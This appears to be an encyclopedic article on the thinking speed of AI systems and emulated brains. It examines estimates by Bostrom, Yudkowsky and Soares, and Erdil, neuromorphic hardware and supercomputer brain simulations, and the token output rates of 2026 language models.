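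Some laboratories at the time promised results within 72 hours. That wait is 8,200 years of thought at a millionfold speed-up and 82 years at ten-thousandfold. Either is ample time to plan the next order, so the length of the scenario depends far more on the laboratories' turnaround time than on the speed-up. The scenario works only if thinking can replace the many failed experiments that such a project would normally need.

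### Bostrom's speed superintelligence

Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human intellect can, but faster by several powers of ten. His simplest example is a whole-brain emulation, a computer model that copies a particular brain closely enough to behave as it does, running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon (assuming a thesis takes four years). At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

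He distinguishes this from quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a human mind and much cleverer, and from collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller minds working together. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same online discussion, gives companies, governments and academic fields as examples of groups that move more slowly than the people in them.

The comparison of 200 hertz with 2 gigahertz appears later in the same chapter, in a list of the hardware advantages of digital minds. Bostrom calls 200 hertz the neuron's peak speed. He infers that the brain must rely on parallel processing and is subject to Feldman's hundred-step limit. He does not infer that a digital mind would think ten million times faster than a person. His speed-ups of 10,000 and a million are illustrations that he does not derive from the ratio.

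### A discount of a thousand

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draw a conclusion about thinking speed. They compare transistors that switch billions of times per second with "unusually fast neurons" that spike a hundred times per second. At one billion switches per second, the ratio is ten million. They then suppose that one spike takes 1,000 transistor operations, which leaves a speed-up of 10,000 on modern hardware.

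In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they meant 1,000 operations in series. Some readers had taken the figure as the total work in a spike, which would be far too low, since a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers has about 20,000 transistors. Yudkowsky and Soares picture hundreds of transistors that represent one neuron's state and change 1,000 times in a row for every spike, with each change depending on the one before. This estimate covers only passing on a spike. Nobody knows how many transistors it takes to simulate a neuron's "choice" of whether to fire, but the two would be surprised if the shortest chain needed well over 1,000 switches.

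Taken literally, their estimate is cautious. A modern transistor switches in about 10 picoseconds, so 1,000 switches in sequence take 10 nanoseconds, a millionth of the 10 milliseconds between spikes at 100 hertz. Their figure of 10,000 assumes that each of the 1,000 steps takes a full clock cycle of one nanosecond.

They also write that they use transistors to set a lower bound on what physics allows, not to predict what a faithful simulation of a neuron would need. They think physics allows minds tens of thousands of times faster than ours, if not millions or billions. The 2008 chapter also makes a claim about what is physically possible, but other texts, such as the book's supplement on nanotechnology, make claims about machines that someone will actually build. The AI researcher Ege Erdil recalls that Yudkowsky, in a debate with Hanson, gave clock rates as a major reason to expect computers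 to beat brains once they run the right algorithms. Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024) is the most detailed criticism of that argument.

### The argument in premises

A claim about actual machines needs all of the following:

- A neuron takes about 5 milliseconds per step.
- A processor takes about half a nanosecond per step.
- A fixed and modest number of processor steps can do the work of one neural step.
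- The processor can take these steps without waiting for data from memory or signals from elsewhere in the machine.
- The whole mind then speeds up by the same factor as its parts.

The figure for neurons is less certain than the speed of processors, which nobody disputes. Von Neumann's recovery time of 5 milliseconds corresponds to 200 spikes per second, McCulloch gave 200 as the rate of occasional bursts, and Kurzweil used 200 calculations per second in 1999. Yudkowsky's chapter cites no measurement for the neuron figure. Bostrom had used about 100 signals per second in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*.

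A rate of 200 hertz is too low as a peak for all neurons, because fast-spiking cells in human tissue averaged 338 spikes per second over half a second. It is a plausible top rate for an ordinary cortical neuron, but at least a hundred times the average rate, which AI Impacts put at 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. The important time for the speed of thought, though, is how soon one neuron can make the next one respond, which was 1 to 5 milliseconds in slices of rat cortex. The 5 milliseconds between spikes at 200 hertz is therefore at the slow end, and the ratio could be as low as 2 million.

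A copy of a brain also has to get the timing of spikes right. Neurons do not fire on a common clock, and a cell that fires once a second may still time that spike to within a few milliseconds. Computer models of neural networks often advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, which means fifty steps in the 5 milliseconds between spikes at 200 hertz. If each of those fifty steps took 1,000 clock cycles, the speed-up would fall from 10,000 to 200.

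### How many steps one neuron needs

The best test of the 1,000-step allowance is *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), a study by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London that Carlsmith used. They sent random patterns of spikes to the 1,278 synapses of a computer model of a pyramidal cell, a large excitatory neuron, from a rat's cortex. They recorded when the model cell fired and trained artificial neural networks to predict its output for each millisecond. Accurate predictions required a network of five to eight layers. When they removed the model cell's NMDA receptors, channels that let nearby inputs strengthen one another, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

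Their result is the standard evidence that a spike is not equivalent to one switching event. But five to eight layers require few operations in series. Suppose a layer takes input from all 1,278 synapses over the previous 150 milliseconds. A machine with enough adders can sum the roughly 190,000 products of inputs and weights in 18 rounds of pairwise addition. With one multiplication before the additions and one adjustment after them, a layer takes 20 operations in series. At four clock steps per operation, seven layers take 560 steps. A 2-gigahertz machine would finish these in 0.28 microseconds, about 1/3,600 of the millisecond they represent.

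This is 2,800 steps for every 5 milliseconds, nearly three times what Yudkowsky and Soares allowed. It is probably an overestimate, because the later layers have far fewer inputs. So their guess about the length of the chain was good, at least for this model of a neuron.

Carlsmith estimates that simulating one neuron with a seven-layer network takes about 10 million multiplications per millisecond. A machine that did them all in parallel for 86 billion neurons would need 8.6 × 10¹⁷ multipliers. At 20,000 transistors per multiplier, it would need as many transistors as 236 billion of AMD's MI350P cards contain.

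Later work has greatly reduced this. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2024), Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same detailed cell model with fewer than 10,000 learned parameters. Their model carries a small internal memory from one millisecond to the next, so it does not have to reexamine past input each time. With one multiplier per parameter, the machine shrinks to the equivalent of about 240 million cards. However, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex* (2024), Ido Aizenbud, Segev and colleagues found that models of human cells are harder to imitate than models of rat cells.

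None of these studies includes learning, and all reproduce a model neuron, which may omit things a real one does. The number of layers also depends on the type of network and the accuracy the researchers require. Still, the evidence suggests that imitating a neuron takes a great deal of parallel work but adds only a modest delay. Dettmers (2015) had already likened a neuron to a small neural network and estimated that the brain performs at least 10²¹ operations per second. At that rate, a copy of the brain would cost much more to build, but it would run no slower if the builder could afford enough multipliers.

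The next table shows how much of the speed-up survives as the chain gets longer, for a processor at 2 gigahertz:

| Clock steps in series per neural step | Time taken | Speed-up if a neural step takes 5 milliseconds | If it takes 0.5 milliseconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 nanoseconds | 10 million | 1 million |
| 1,000 | 0.5 microseconds | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 50 microseconds | 100 | 10 |
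| 1 million | 0.5 milliseconds | 10 | None |
| 10 million | 5 milliseconds | None | Ten times slower than life |

At 200 hertz, removing the machine's advantage takes ten million steps in series. Nothing in the studies of single neurons comes near that.

### Waiting for data

Erdil objects that a clock step is too short for a chip to do anything useful. His example is Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020 that runs at 1.41 billion steps per second. Reading a value from the chip's nearest memory takes about 30 steps, and reading one from the next level takes 200 to 350. A matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, or about 6,300 steps. A multiplication large enough to keep most of the chip busy takes about 100 microseconds, or 141,000 steps.

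These delays reduce the speed-up far more than the complexity of neurons does. Suppose the A100 runs the seven-layer imitation of a neuron as seven matrix multiplications. If each takes 4.5 microseconds, the chip simulates a millisecond of the neuron's activity in 31.5 microseconds, which is 32 times faster than the neuron. If each takes 100 microseconds, the chip needs 0.7 milliseconds and is only 1.4 times faster. The same layers on ideal hardware were 3,600 times faster.

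Much of this delay occurs because an AI chip uses the same multipliers for one layer after another and has to fetch new weights for each. A commenter on Erdil's essay proposed giving every weight its own multiplier. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, this would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as Nvidia's H100 chip. The commenter estimated that each layer would then run roughly a million times faster than a step in the brain.

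Erdil replied that a machine with 10¹⁵ multipliers, roughly one per synapse on high estimates, would cover 2 square kilometers. Light takes over 3 microseconds to travel a kilometer, so he thought such a machine could take only about 300,000 steps per second. The commenter answered that each region could keep its fast clock and only messages between regions would take longer.

Signal delays in the brain suggest how compact a faster copy would have to be. A long fiber in the brain takes about 10 milliseconds to carry a signal 10 centimeters. In a copy running 10,000 times faster, the same signal has one microsecond, enough to travel 200 meters along an optical fiber. In a copy running a million times faster, it has 10 nanoseconds, enough for 2 meters. Two square kilometers of silicon would therefore have to be stacked to the size of a large building for a 10,000-fold speed-up, or a wardrobe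 for a million-fold one.

Signals between neighboring neurons allow even less time. If one neuron responds a millisecond after another, a copy running 10,000 times faster has 100 nanoseconds for everything between the two spikes. The A100 needs 140 to 250 nanoseconds just to read a value from its second level of memory. Modern transistors are fast enough for the speed-up that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, but AI chips like the A100 are too slow. A purpose-built machine might be fast enough if it kept each neuron's data beside the circuits that use it.

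*Brain performance in TEPS*, by AI Impacts, measures brains and computers in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the number of connections along which a system can send a signal each second. Designers can build hardware that does one kind of calculation much faster than a general-purpose computer, but AI Impacts expected substantially smaller gains in communication.

### The critics' case and the remaining speed-up

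The critics' argument is strongest when they apply these delays to a real AI system. Erdil considered a language model with about 100 layers and two large matrix multiplications per layer, all done in series. At 100 microseconds per multiplication, the model takes 20 milliseconds per token, so it produces 50 tokens per second. It can write many texts at once, but it has to produce the tokens in each text one at a time. Systems that keep the weights closer to the multipliers have since gone well past this rate.

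He estimated that 50 tokens per second is about 20 words per second, while a fast typist writes one. The machine therefore writes about 20 times faster, but computers multiply large numbers at least ten billion times faster than people do. Because the ratio varies so much between tasks, we learn little from a single figure for "thinking speed". By that measure, a pocket calculator thinks faster than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Better answers also tend to take longer, and GPT-4 wrote each token more slowly than the weaker GPT-3.5.

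Erdil preferred to compare throughput. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, it is about equal to an H100 and has enough computing power to run a language model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. He concluded that the AI models of early 2024 did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

This goes too far because it ignores latency, which he had just shown to be so important for chips. A brain that takes 5 milliseconds per layer needs half a second to get through 100 layers, so it could write only two tokens per second in sequence, however many operations it performed in parallel. By Erdil's figures, the chip takes 0.2 milliseconds per layer with all its delays included, which makes it 25 times faster.

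Several people who replied to Erdil gave up the ratio of ten million but defended a speed-up of 10 to 100. One argued that an AI able to run a company could research tax law, write job advertisements and redesign its product 10 to 100 times faster than a human founder, except when it had to wait for other people. At 25 times human speed, a year of such work takes about two weeks. Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement that small advantages compound, and they give the Spanish conquistadors as an example. The example is loose, since the conquistadors also had steel, horses, local allies and the help of epidemics.

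Another commenter defended a much larger speed-up on the basis of power. A processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimeter of silicon and a brain about 0.01, so the commenter argued that a chip could run the brain's computation far faster. But the processor figure counts only the silicon. AMD's MI350P, including its cooling, gives off 600 watts from 1.2 liters, or 0.5 watts per cubic centimeter, which is about 50 times as much as a brain rather than 100,000 times.

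A faithful copy of a brain would go through the same steps as the original, so the whole mind would speed up as much as its parts did. An AI system with a different design may need more steps or fewer. Suppose a language model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning to solve a problem that takes a person ten minutes. At 20 milliseconds per token, it passes through a million layers in sequence and finishes in 200 seconds. The person has time for only 120,000 neural steps. Each layer is 25 times faster than a neural step, but the model goes through about eight times as many steps, so it solves the problem only three times as fast.

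## Electronic neurons and simulated brains: the speeds achieved

Engineers at Heidelberg University have built electronic neurons that run 10,000 times faster than living ones, and a network of several thousand of them behaves much as conventional simulations predict. Large brain simulations on supercomputers have mostly run slower than real time, by factors of 15 to over 2,000, mainly because of the time processors spend exchanging spikes and fetching data. No system of either kind reproduces a human mind, so these speeds are better evidence about hardware than about how fast a copied person would think.

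### Neurons with real capacitors

The Heidelberg systems, called BrainScaleS, use neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons. An ordinary computer calculates a neuron's voltage by solving an equation step by step. In BrainScaleS, each neuron has a capacitor whose voltage rises and falls as a membrane's would, and the circuit sends a digital pulse when that voltage crosses a threshold.

The size of the capacitor largely determines the speed. A membrane or capacitor loses its charge over a characteristic time equal to its resistance multiplied by its capacitance. A cortical neuron typically has a resistance of 100 million ohms and a capacitance of 100 trillionths of a farad, which give a characteristic time of 10 milliseconds. A capacitor small enough to fit beside hundreds of others on a chip has a capacitance of only around 2 trillionths of a farad. With a resistance of 500,000 ohms,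 its characteristic time is one microsecond, or 10,000 times shorter.

A designer could slow this circuit to biological speed by raising the resistance to 5 billion ohms. The currents would then be tens of trillionths of an ampere, so low that small differences between transistors would have large effects. According to *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015), the BrainScaleS engineers chose larger currents to make their circuits more precise, and with small capacitors this ruled out neurons that run at biological speed. *Characterization of Off-wafer Pulse Communication in BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (2026) adds that high acceleration lets designers pack the circuits more densely. The speed is therefore partly a by-product of making the neurons small and precise.

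BrainScaleS-1 occupies an uncut silicon wafer 20 centimeters across. *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System* (2026) reports that it has a capacity of nearly 200,000 neurons and about 44 million synapses and runs 10,000 times faster than biology. *A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (Heinemann and Schemmel, 2026) reports that its successor, BrainScaleS-2, runs 1,000 times faster than biology and has 512 neurons and 131,072 synapses per chip. The lower speed gives the chip's built-in processor ten times as long to calculate how each synapse should change.

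### A year in 53 minutes

Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, ran a year of activity in the cortical microcircuit on BrainScaleS-1 in 53 minutes. The microcircuit is a standard model of the tissue under a square millimeter of cortical surface. Its neurons fired at rates similar to those in a conventional simulation, and still did so after the simulated year.

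The researchers had to shrink the network to fit the wafer, from about 80,000 neurons and 300 million synapses in the original model to 7,712 neurons and 2.4 million synapses. Those 7,712 neurons are about 4 percent of the wafer's nominal number. To give each neuron enough inputs, the researchers had to join several neuron circuits together, and the wafer's wiring limited which neurons they could connect.

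Setting up an experiment also takes time. Loading the network took about a minute. After that, changing the inputs and synapse strengths and running ten simulated seconds of activity took about ten seconds in all, although the activity itself took only a millisecond. With the same overhead, a simulated day would take about 19 seconds, a speed-up of 4,600. This is another example of Wiener's point about the slowest part, since a network reaches the full speed-up of 10,000 only if it runs undisturbed for a long time. *The Operating System of the Neuromorphic BrainScaleS-1 System* (2020) notes that the design is not mainly meant for robots or sensors, because their signals would reach the network 10,000 times too slowly.

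BrainScaleS-1 supports the idea that a network speeds up when all its parts do, but it also shows that the speed-up can fall far below the ratio of component speeds. Logic circuits of its generation switch in less than a tenth of a nanosecond, so von Neumann's recovery time of 5 milliseconds is at least 50 million times as long. BrainScaleS-1's speed-up of 10,000 is at most a five-thousandth of that ratio. Yudkowsky and Soares also arrived at 10,000, but the agreement is a coincidence, because the BrainScaleS-1 figure comes from the capacitors and currents its Heidelberg engineers chose.

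Matching the human brain's synapse count would take about 2.3 million of these wafers. Schmidt and colleagues put the worst-case power of one system at 2 kilowatts, so all of them would draw up to 4.6 gigawatts, nearly the full output of the power stations at Niagara. At their present size, the modules would fill a cube about 44 meters across. A signal crosses that distance in an optical fiber in 0.22 microseconds, or 2.2 milliseconds of the network's time. That delay is tolerable because signals take around 10 milliseconds to travel along long fibers in the brain. The chips use manufacturing technology from 1999, so a modern version could be much smaller.

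Spikes take longer to pass between chips than the distance alone requires. Ilmberger and Schemmel (2025), in *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system*, linked chips with delays of up to 1.3 microseconds. At 1,000 times biological speed, this equals 1.3 milliseconds in a brain, about the delay of a fast connection between neighboring neurons. At 10,000 times, it would equal 13 milliseconds, too slow for neighboring neurons. Heinemann and Schemmel have designed a routing chip that cuts the delay to about 16 nanoseconds per link, but so far only in simulation.

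### Large simulations on supercomputers

Researchers usually give the speed of a simulation as a real-time factor, the computing time divided by the biological time simulated. A factor of 100 means that one second of brain activity takes 100 seconds to compute.

In 2009, IBM researchers simulated a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses on a Blue Gene supercomputer with 147,456 processors. They called the model cat-scale, but it was comparable to a cat's cortex only in size. The neuroscientist Henry Markram publicly objected that its neurons were too simple to amount to a cat's cortex. According to *Connecting the Brain to Itself through an Emulation*, an earlier Blue Gene run took over an hour to simulate one second of activity in 22 million neurons, though those neurons were far more detailed.

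In 2013, Japanese and German researchers used 82,944 processors of the K computer in Kobe to simulate 1.73 billion randomly connected neurons. Simulating one second of their activity took 40 minutes. A later model on the same machine simulated a human-scale cerebellum, the region at the back of the brain that contains most of the brain's neurons. It ran 578 times slower than real time, as Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) report in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

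Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, simulated 86 billion neurons, the human total, on 14,012 graphics chips, but with fewer synapses than a real brain. Their real-time factor was 65 when neurons fired 7 times a second and 119 at 30 times a second. Computing time less than doubled while the firing rate more than quadrupled, which means that much of the computation must be needed regardless of how often neurons fire.

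The 2025 model of the mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer has far fewer neurons but much more detail. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle told GeekWire that it divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments and takes at most 32 seconds to simulate one biological second. He said simulations this detailed are often thousands of times slower than real time. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues ran a simpler model of the macaque monkey's visual cortex that took about 15 seconds per biological second (*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, 2025). They calculated that Europe's JUPITER supercomputer could hold a network the size of the human cortex, but the largest network they ran had 230 million neurons.

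The largest simulation so far is from September 2026. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on China's LineShine supercomputer. The main computation took about 49 minutes, but they report no real-time factor.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Real-time factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat-scale cortex, Blue Gene, 2009 | 1 billion | 10 trillion | Simple | 100 to 1,000 |
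| Random network, K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | Simple | 2,400 |
| Human-scale brain, 14,012 graphics chips, 2022 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Simple | 65 to 119 |
| Macaque visual cortex, 32 graphics chips, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24 billion | Simple | 15 |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | Up to 32 |
| Human-scale brain, LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Simple | Not reported |

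### Why most ran slower than life

Raw computing speed was not the main obstacle. The parts of LineShine that Feng and colleagues used can in principle do 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, but the simulation sustained about 1 percent of that. The mouse model used less than 2 percent of Fugaku's rated speed.

Much of the rest went on communication. LineShine divided the brain among nearly 300,000 processes, and each sent its spikes to an average of 19,000 others in messages of about 357 bytes. Supercomputer links typically need packets of several thousand bytes to approach full speed, so messages this small would use only about 4 percent of their capacity. Feng and colleagues bundled messages travelling the same way. They also used the brain's own delays, since a spike that isn't due for many steps can travel while the processors do other work. The whole program ran 59 to 262 percent faster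 with the new method than with the standard one.

Memory traffic also slows the processors. When a spike arrives, a processor has to find the spike's targets, which are scattered through memory, and do a tiny calculation for each one. The processor spends more time waiting for data than calculating.

The third cause is the time step. With the common step of 0.1 milliseconds, a simulator has to do 10,000 rounds of computation for each second of biological time. Lu and colleagues used steps of a full millisecond, which reduced the computation but caused errors of about 5 percent in the neurons' voltages within one second. They also left out the signal delays between neurons.

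Short time steps limit how fast a conventional machine can run a simulation. A message takes at least 1.07 microseconds to cross one link in LineShine. If processors had to exchange spikes after every 0.1-millisecond step, the simulation could run at most 93 times faster than real time, even if the calculations took no time. If they could wait a millisecond between exchanges, the limit would be about 930 times. BrainScaleS avoids this limit because its circuits run continuously rather than in steps.

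The real-time factors also reflect what the researchers wanted, since they generally used bigger machines to simulate more neurons rather than to run the same number faster. The largest models therefore show how many neurons the hardware could hold, and a smaller model on the same hardware could have run faster.

*How Amdahl's Law limits the performance of large artificial neural networks* argues that computers made of conventional processors can never simulate a whole brain in real time. Amdahl's law says that the part of a job that cannot be divided limits the gain from adding processors. If that part is 1 percent of the work, even a million processors can finish the job at most 100 times faster than one. The law rules out real time only if the indivisible part of each step takes longer to compute than the time the step simulates. None of the human-scale runs above has reached real time,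 but a slowdown of 65 times on graphics chips with 16 gigabytes of memory each doesn't suggest a permanent barrier.

### Smaller networks that outran life

The cortical microcircuit is a useful benchmark because many groups have run it. In *Fast simulations of highly-connected spiking cortical models using GPUs* (2020), simulating one second of biological time took 62.7 seconds on a desktop processor and 1.06 seconds on a graphics card made for games. SpiNNaker, a neuromorphic computer built from many small digital processors, had reached real time in 2019. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021) describes the first graphics-chip system to run faster than real time. By 2023, a German group using reprogrammable chips was running the model 20 times faster than real time.

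The digital simulation's speedup was 20, far below the 10,000 of BrainScaleS, but the simulation kept all 80,000 neurons and their 300 million synapses, while BrainScaleS ran a tenth of the neurons and less than a hundredth of the synapses. Schmidt and colleagues explain that small digital simulations have a different limit. Each step needs a minimum number of calculations in sequence, and once the network is small enough, adding processors can't shorten that sequence.

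A simulation can average one simulated second per real second and still run late on some steps. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) points out that a true real-time simulator must handle all of each step's spikes within that step. A robot controlled by a simulated brain would need this, because a burst of activity that made some steps late would delay its movements.

Size alone doesn't prevent a simulation from running in real time. *Towards the Simulation of a Realistic Large-Scale Spiking Network* reports that a Japanese group used 1,280 processors to run a simulated cerebellum the size of a cat's, with over a billion simple neurons, in real time. The cerebellum is easier to simulate at this speed because its wiring is regular and mostly local, so each processor exchanges most of its spikes with a few neighboring processors.

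### The 2008 roadmap

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) set out what it would take to copy a particular brain into a computer. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that below some level of detail, the brain's workings make no difference to the mind beyond their average effects. They also assumed that scientists could understand the parts at that level well enough to model them, and that a practical computer could run the model.

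The recent simulations mostly test the last assumption, for which the roadmap's figures hold up fairly well. The roadmap estimated that simulating simple spiking neurons in real time would take 10¹⁸ operations per second. LineShine exceeds that on paper but sustained only 2.4 × 10¹⁶ in the brain simulation. This fits what Zanichelli and colleagues had said a year earlier, that memory and the links between processors were the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammal-sized brains.

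For neurons divided into compartments, the roadmap estimated 10²² operations per second. The mouse cortex simulation gives a comparable figure. Fugaku sustained about 7.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of biological time, or 26 billion operations per neuron per biological second. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would require 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second, within a factor of five of the roadmap's estimate. If the work grew in proportion to the number of neurons, running such a model in real time would take about 300,000 Fugakus.

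The other two assumptions remain open. Zanichelli and colleagues, like the roadmap, use "emulation" only for a model that reproduces a brain's internal causes as well as its outputs. They say nobody knows which details a faithful emulation needs, and no method has yet recorded every spike in a whole brain of any species. The human-scale models fill in most of the missing details with averages and random numbers. Lu and colleagues adjusted their model to match a brain scan of a team member at rest, and the match was close (a correlation of 0.93). When they fed in signals from a visual task, the average correlation across the brain was 0.53. These scans measure blood flow over seconds, so a good match reveals little about individual spikes.

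A real emulation could be harder to run than these models. LineShine saved memory by regenerating synapses from a formula each time it used them, which works only because the model's synapses are random and never change. A copy of a particular person would have to store every learned connection and keep updating it. But the supercomputers above were built for general use, and hardware that kept each synapse beside the circuit using it would avoid much of the memory traffic. The real-time factor for a copied mind could therefore be higher or lower than 65.

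### Hanson on the cost of speed

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) assumes that emulation works and asks what an economy of emulated people, or "ems", would look like. He argues that the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed over a wide range of speeds. Because much of a brain's work is parallel, an owner can double an em's speed by giving it twice as much hardware. An owner can also run two ems at half speed by having them take turns on the same machine. A year of thought therefore costs the same whether it takes a year or a few hours. Drexler's calculation gave the same result for energy.

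If speed costs nothing extra per thought, employers will want fast workers who finish projects early. Hanson also expects the em economy to double every month or so, which would make slow workers' skills obsolete before they had earned back the cost of their training. A worker running at a thousand times human speed would complete a fifty-year career in 18 days.

Beyond some speed, the cost per thought starts to rise, because the hardware is harder to cool and its parts have to communicate faster. Faster ems also have to be closer together to talk without noticeable delays. Hanson's typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a person. If a person doesn't notice a delay of a tenth of a second, such an em doesn't notice a tenth of a millisecond, in which light travels 30 kilometers, so these ems could talk normally across a city. At a million times human speed, they would have to be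 within 30 meters of each other.

The LineShine results give some support, at least over a small range, to the idea that the hardware needed grows in proportion to speed. When Feng and colleagues ran the whole-brain model on four times as many processors, it went 3.8 times faster, so each simulated second took only 6 percent more processor time. Their half-brain model did nearly as well up to four times its original hardware. At eight times, it ran only 5.7 times faster and each simulated second took 41 percent more processor time, because the processors could no longer fully overlap communication with other work.

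Hanson's thousandfold speed-up is far outside the range tested. A simulation with a real-time factor of 65 would have to run 65,000 times faster to reach it. If the number of chips grew in proportion to speed, the model of Lu and colleagues would need about 900 million of the same graphics chips, and even then delays on ordinary links would probably keep it from reaching that speed.

BrainScaleS already exceeds a thousandfold speedup, but its costs don't follow Hanson's rule. Each electronic neuron represents one neuron in the model, and Heinemann and Schemmel note that one circuit cannot alternate between several neurons. The circuits also cannot be paused. Running a network more slowly would therefore not free any hardware for a second network, so the owner of a slow em would pay for as many circuits as the owner of a fast one.

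## How fast AI systems work in 2026

The leading AI models of late 2026 write roughly 15 to 30 times as fast as people speak, and small models on specialized chips write thousands of times as fast. Results on whole jobs are much less consistent. On the same work, AI systems have ranged from several times slower than people to about 90 times faster, and people then needed time to check the output. No AI system comes near the millionfold speed-up that Drexler and Minsky expected from electronic copies of brains.

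### Words per minute

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 writes 103 tokens per second at its highest setting, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 4,600 words per minute. People speak at about 150 words per minute. Marc Brysbaert's review *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019) puts silent reading of English nonfiction at 238 words per minute, and Vivek Dhakal and colleagues found an average typing speed of 52 among 168,000 volunteers in 2018. Fable 5.2 therefore writes about 30 times as fast as people speak, 19 times as fast as they read and nearly 90 times as fast as they type.

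| System | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Compared with speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 54 | 2,400 | 16 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78 | 3,500 | 23 times |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 103 | 4,600 | 31 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips | up to 750 | 34,000 | 225 times |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips | 981 | 44,000 | 290 times |
| Gemma 4 31B on Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | 154,000 | 1,000 times |
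| gpt-oss-120b on Cerebras's CS-4 | over 4,400 | 198,000 | 1,300 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B on Taalas's HC1 | 16,960 | 763,000 | 5,100 times |

The first three rows show speeds in ordinary service. Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has since replaced with GPT-6.2 Astra, and *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* gives the speed of DeepSeek's model. Cerebras, which makes chips the size of a silicon wafer, supplied the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) and for the CS-4 in a press release carried by AI Infra Summit (2026). VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* reports the speed of Kimi K2.6.

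Some of these tests make the hardware look better than it is. The Groq 3 LPX handled one request at a time, while the competing services shared their machines among many customers. Cerebras advertises the CS-4 as up to 30 times faster than systems built from graphics chips, but The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* points out that the claim rests on a single model and unnamed competitors. Cerebras is aiming for 10,000 tokens per second with its next system in 2027.

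### Why gigahertz chips write so slowly

Fable 5.2 takes about 10 milliseconds per token. In that time, a chip running at 2.2 billion steps per second completes 21 million steps. A model takes this long because it must run all its layers for one token before starting the next.

Much of the delay comes from reading the model's parameters from memory. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for any one token. At four bits each, these take up 24.5 gigabytes. AMD's MI350P card reads 4,000 gigabytes per second, so it would need 6 milliseconds to read them, limiting it to about 160 tokens per second. The arithmetic would take only 0.02 milliseconds at the card's peak rate, so its multipliers would be idle more than 99 percent of the time.

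The model needs at least six cards to hold it. Six cards reading their shares at the same time could in principle write nearly 1,000 tokens per second for a single user. Serving one user at a time would be expensive, so operators usually serve many users with each reading. Different tokens use different parts of DeepSeek's model, and a large group of users needs nearly all 1.6 trillion parameters at every step. Six cards take 33 milliseconds to read that many, which limits each user to 30 tokens per second, although the group as a whole gets far more. The actual speed of 78 tokens per second falls between the two limits.

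How fast a model writes therefore depends partly on what the user pays. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Anthropic sells a fast mode that writes up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price per token. A provider can increase speed by sharing each chip among fewer users, or by having a small model guess several tokens ahead so that the large model can check them all in one pass.

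Specialized chips reduce the memory delay. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* describes the Groq 3 LPX as a rack of 256 chips, each with about 500 megabytes of fast on-chip memory. Together they read 40 quadrillion bytes per second, 10,000 times as much as an MI350P. Gemma 4 31B, with 31 billion parameters, fits on about 62 of these chips, which can read the whole model in roughly 3 microseconds. In the test, however, the rack took 290 microseconds per token, because other delays make up most of the time when memory is this fast. The layers still have to run in order, each message between chips takes 350 nanoseconds, and the model has to refer back to a prompt of 100,000 tokens as it writes. Nvidia's own demonstration reached 10,996 tokens per second, or 91 microseconds per token.

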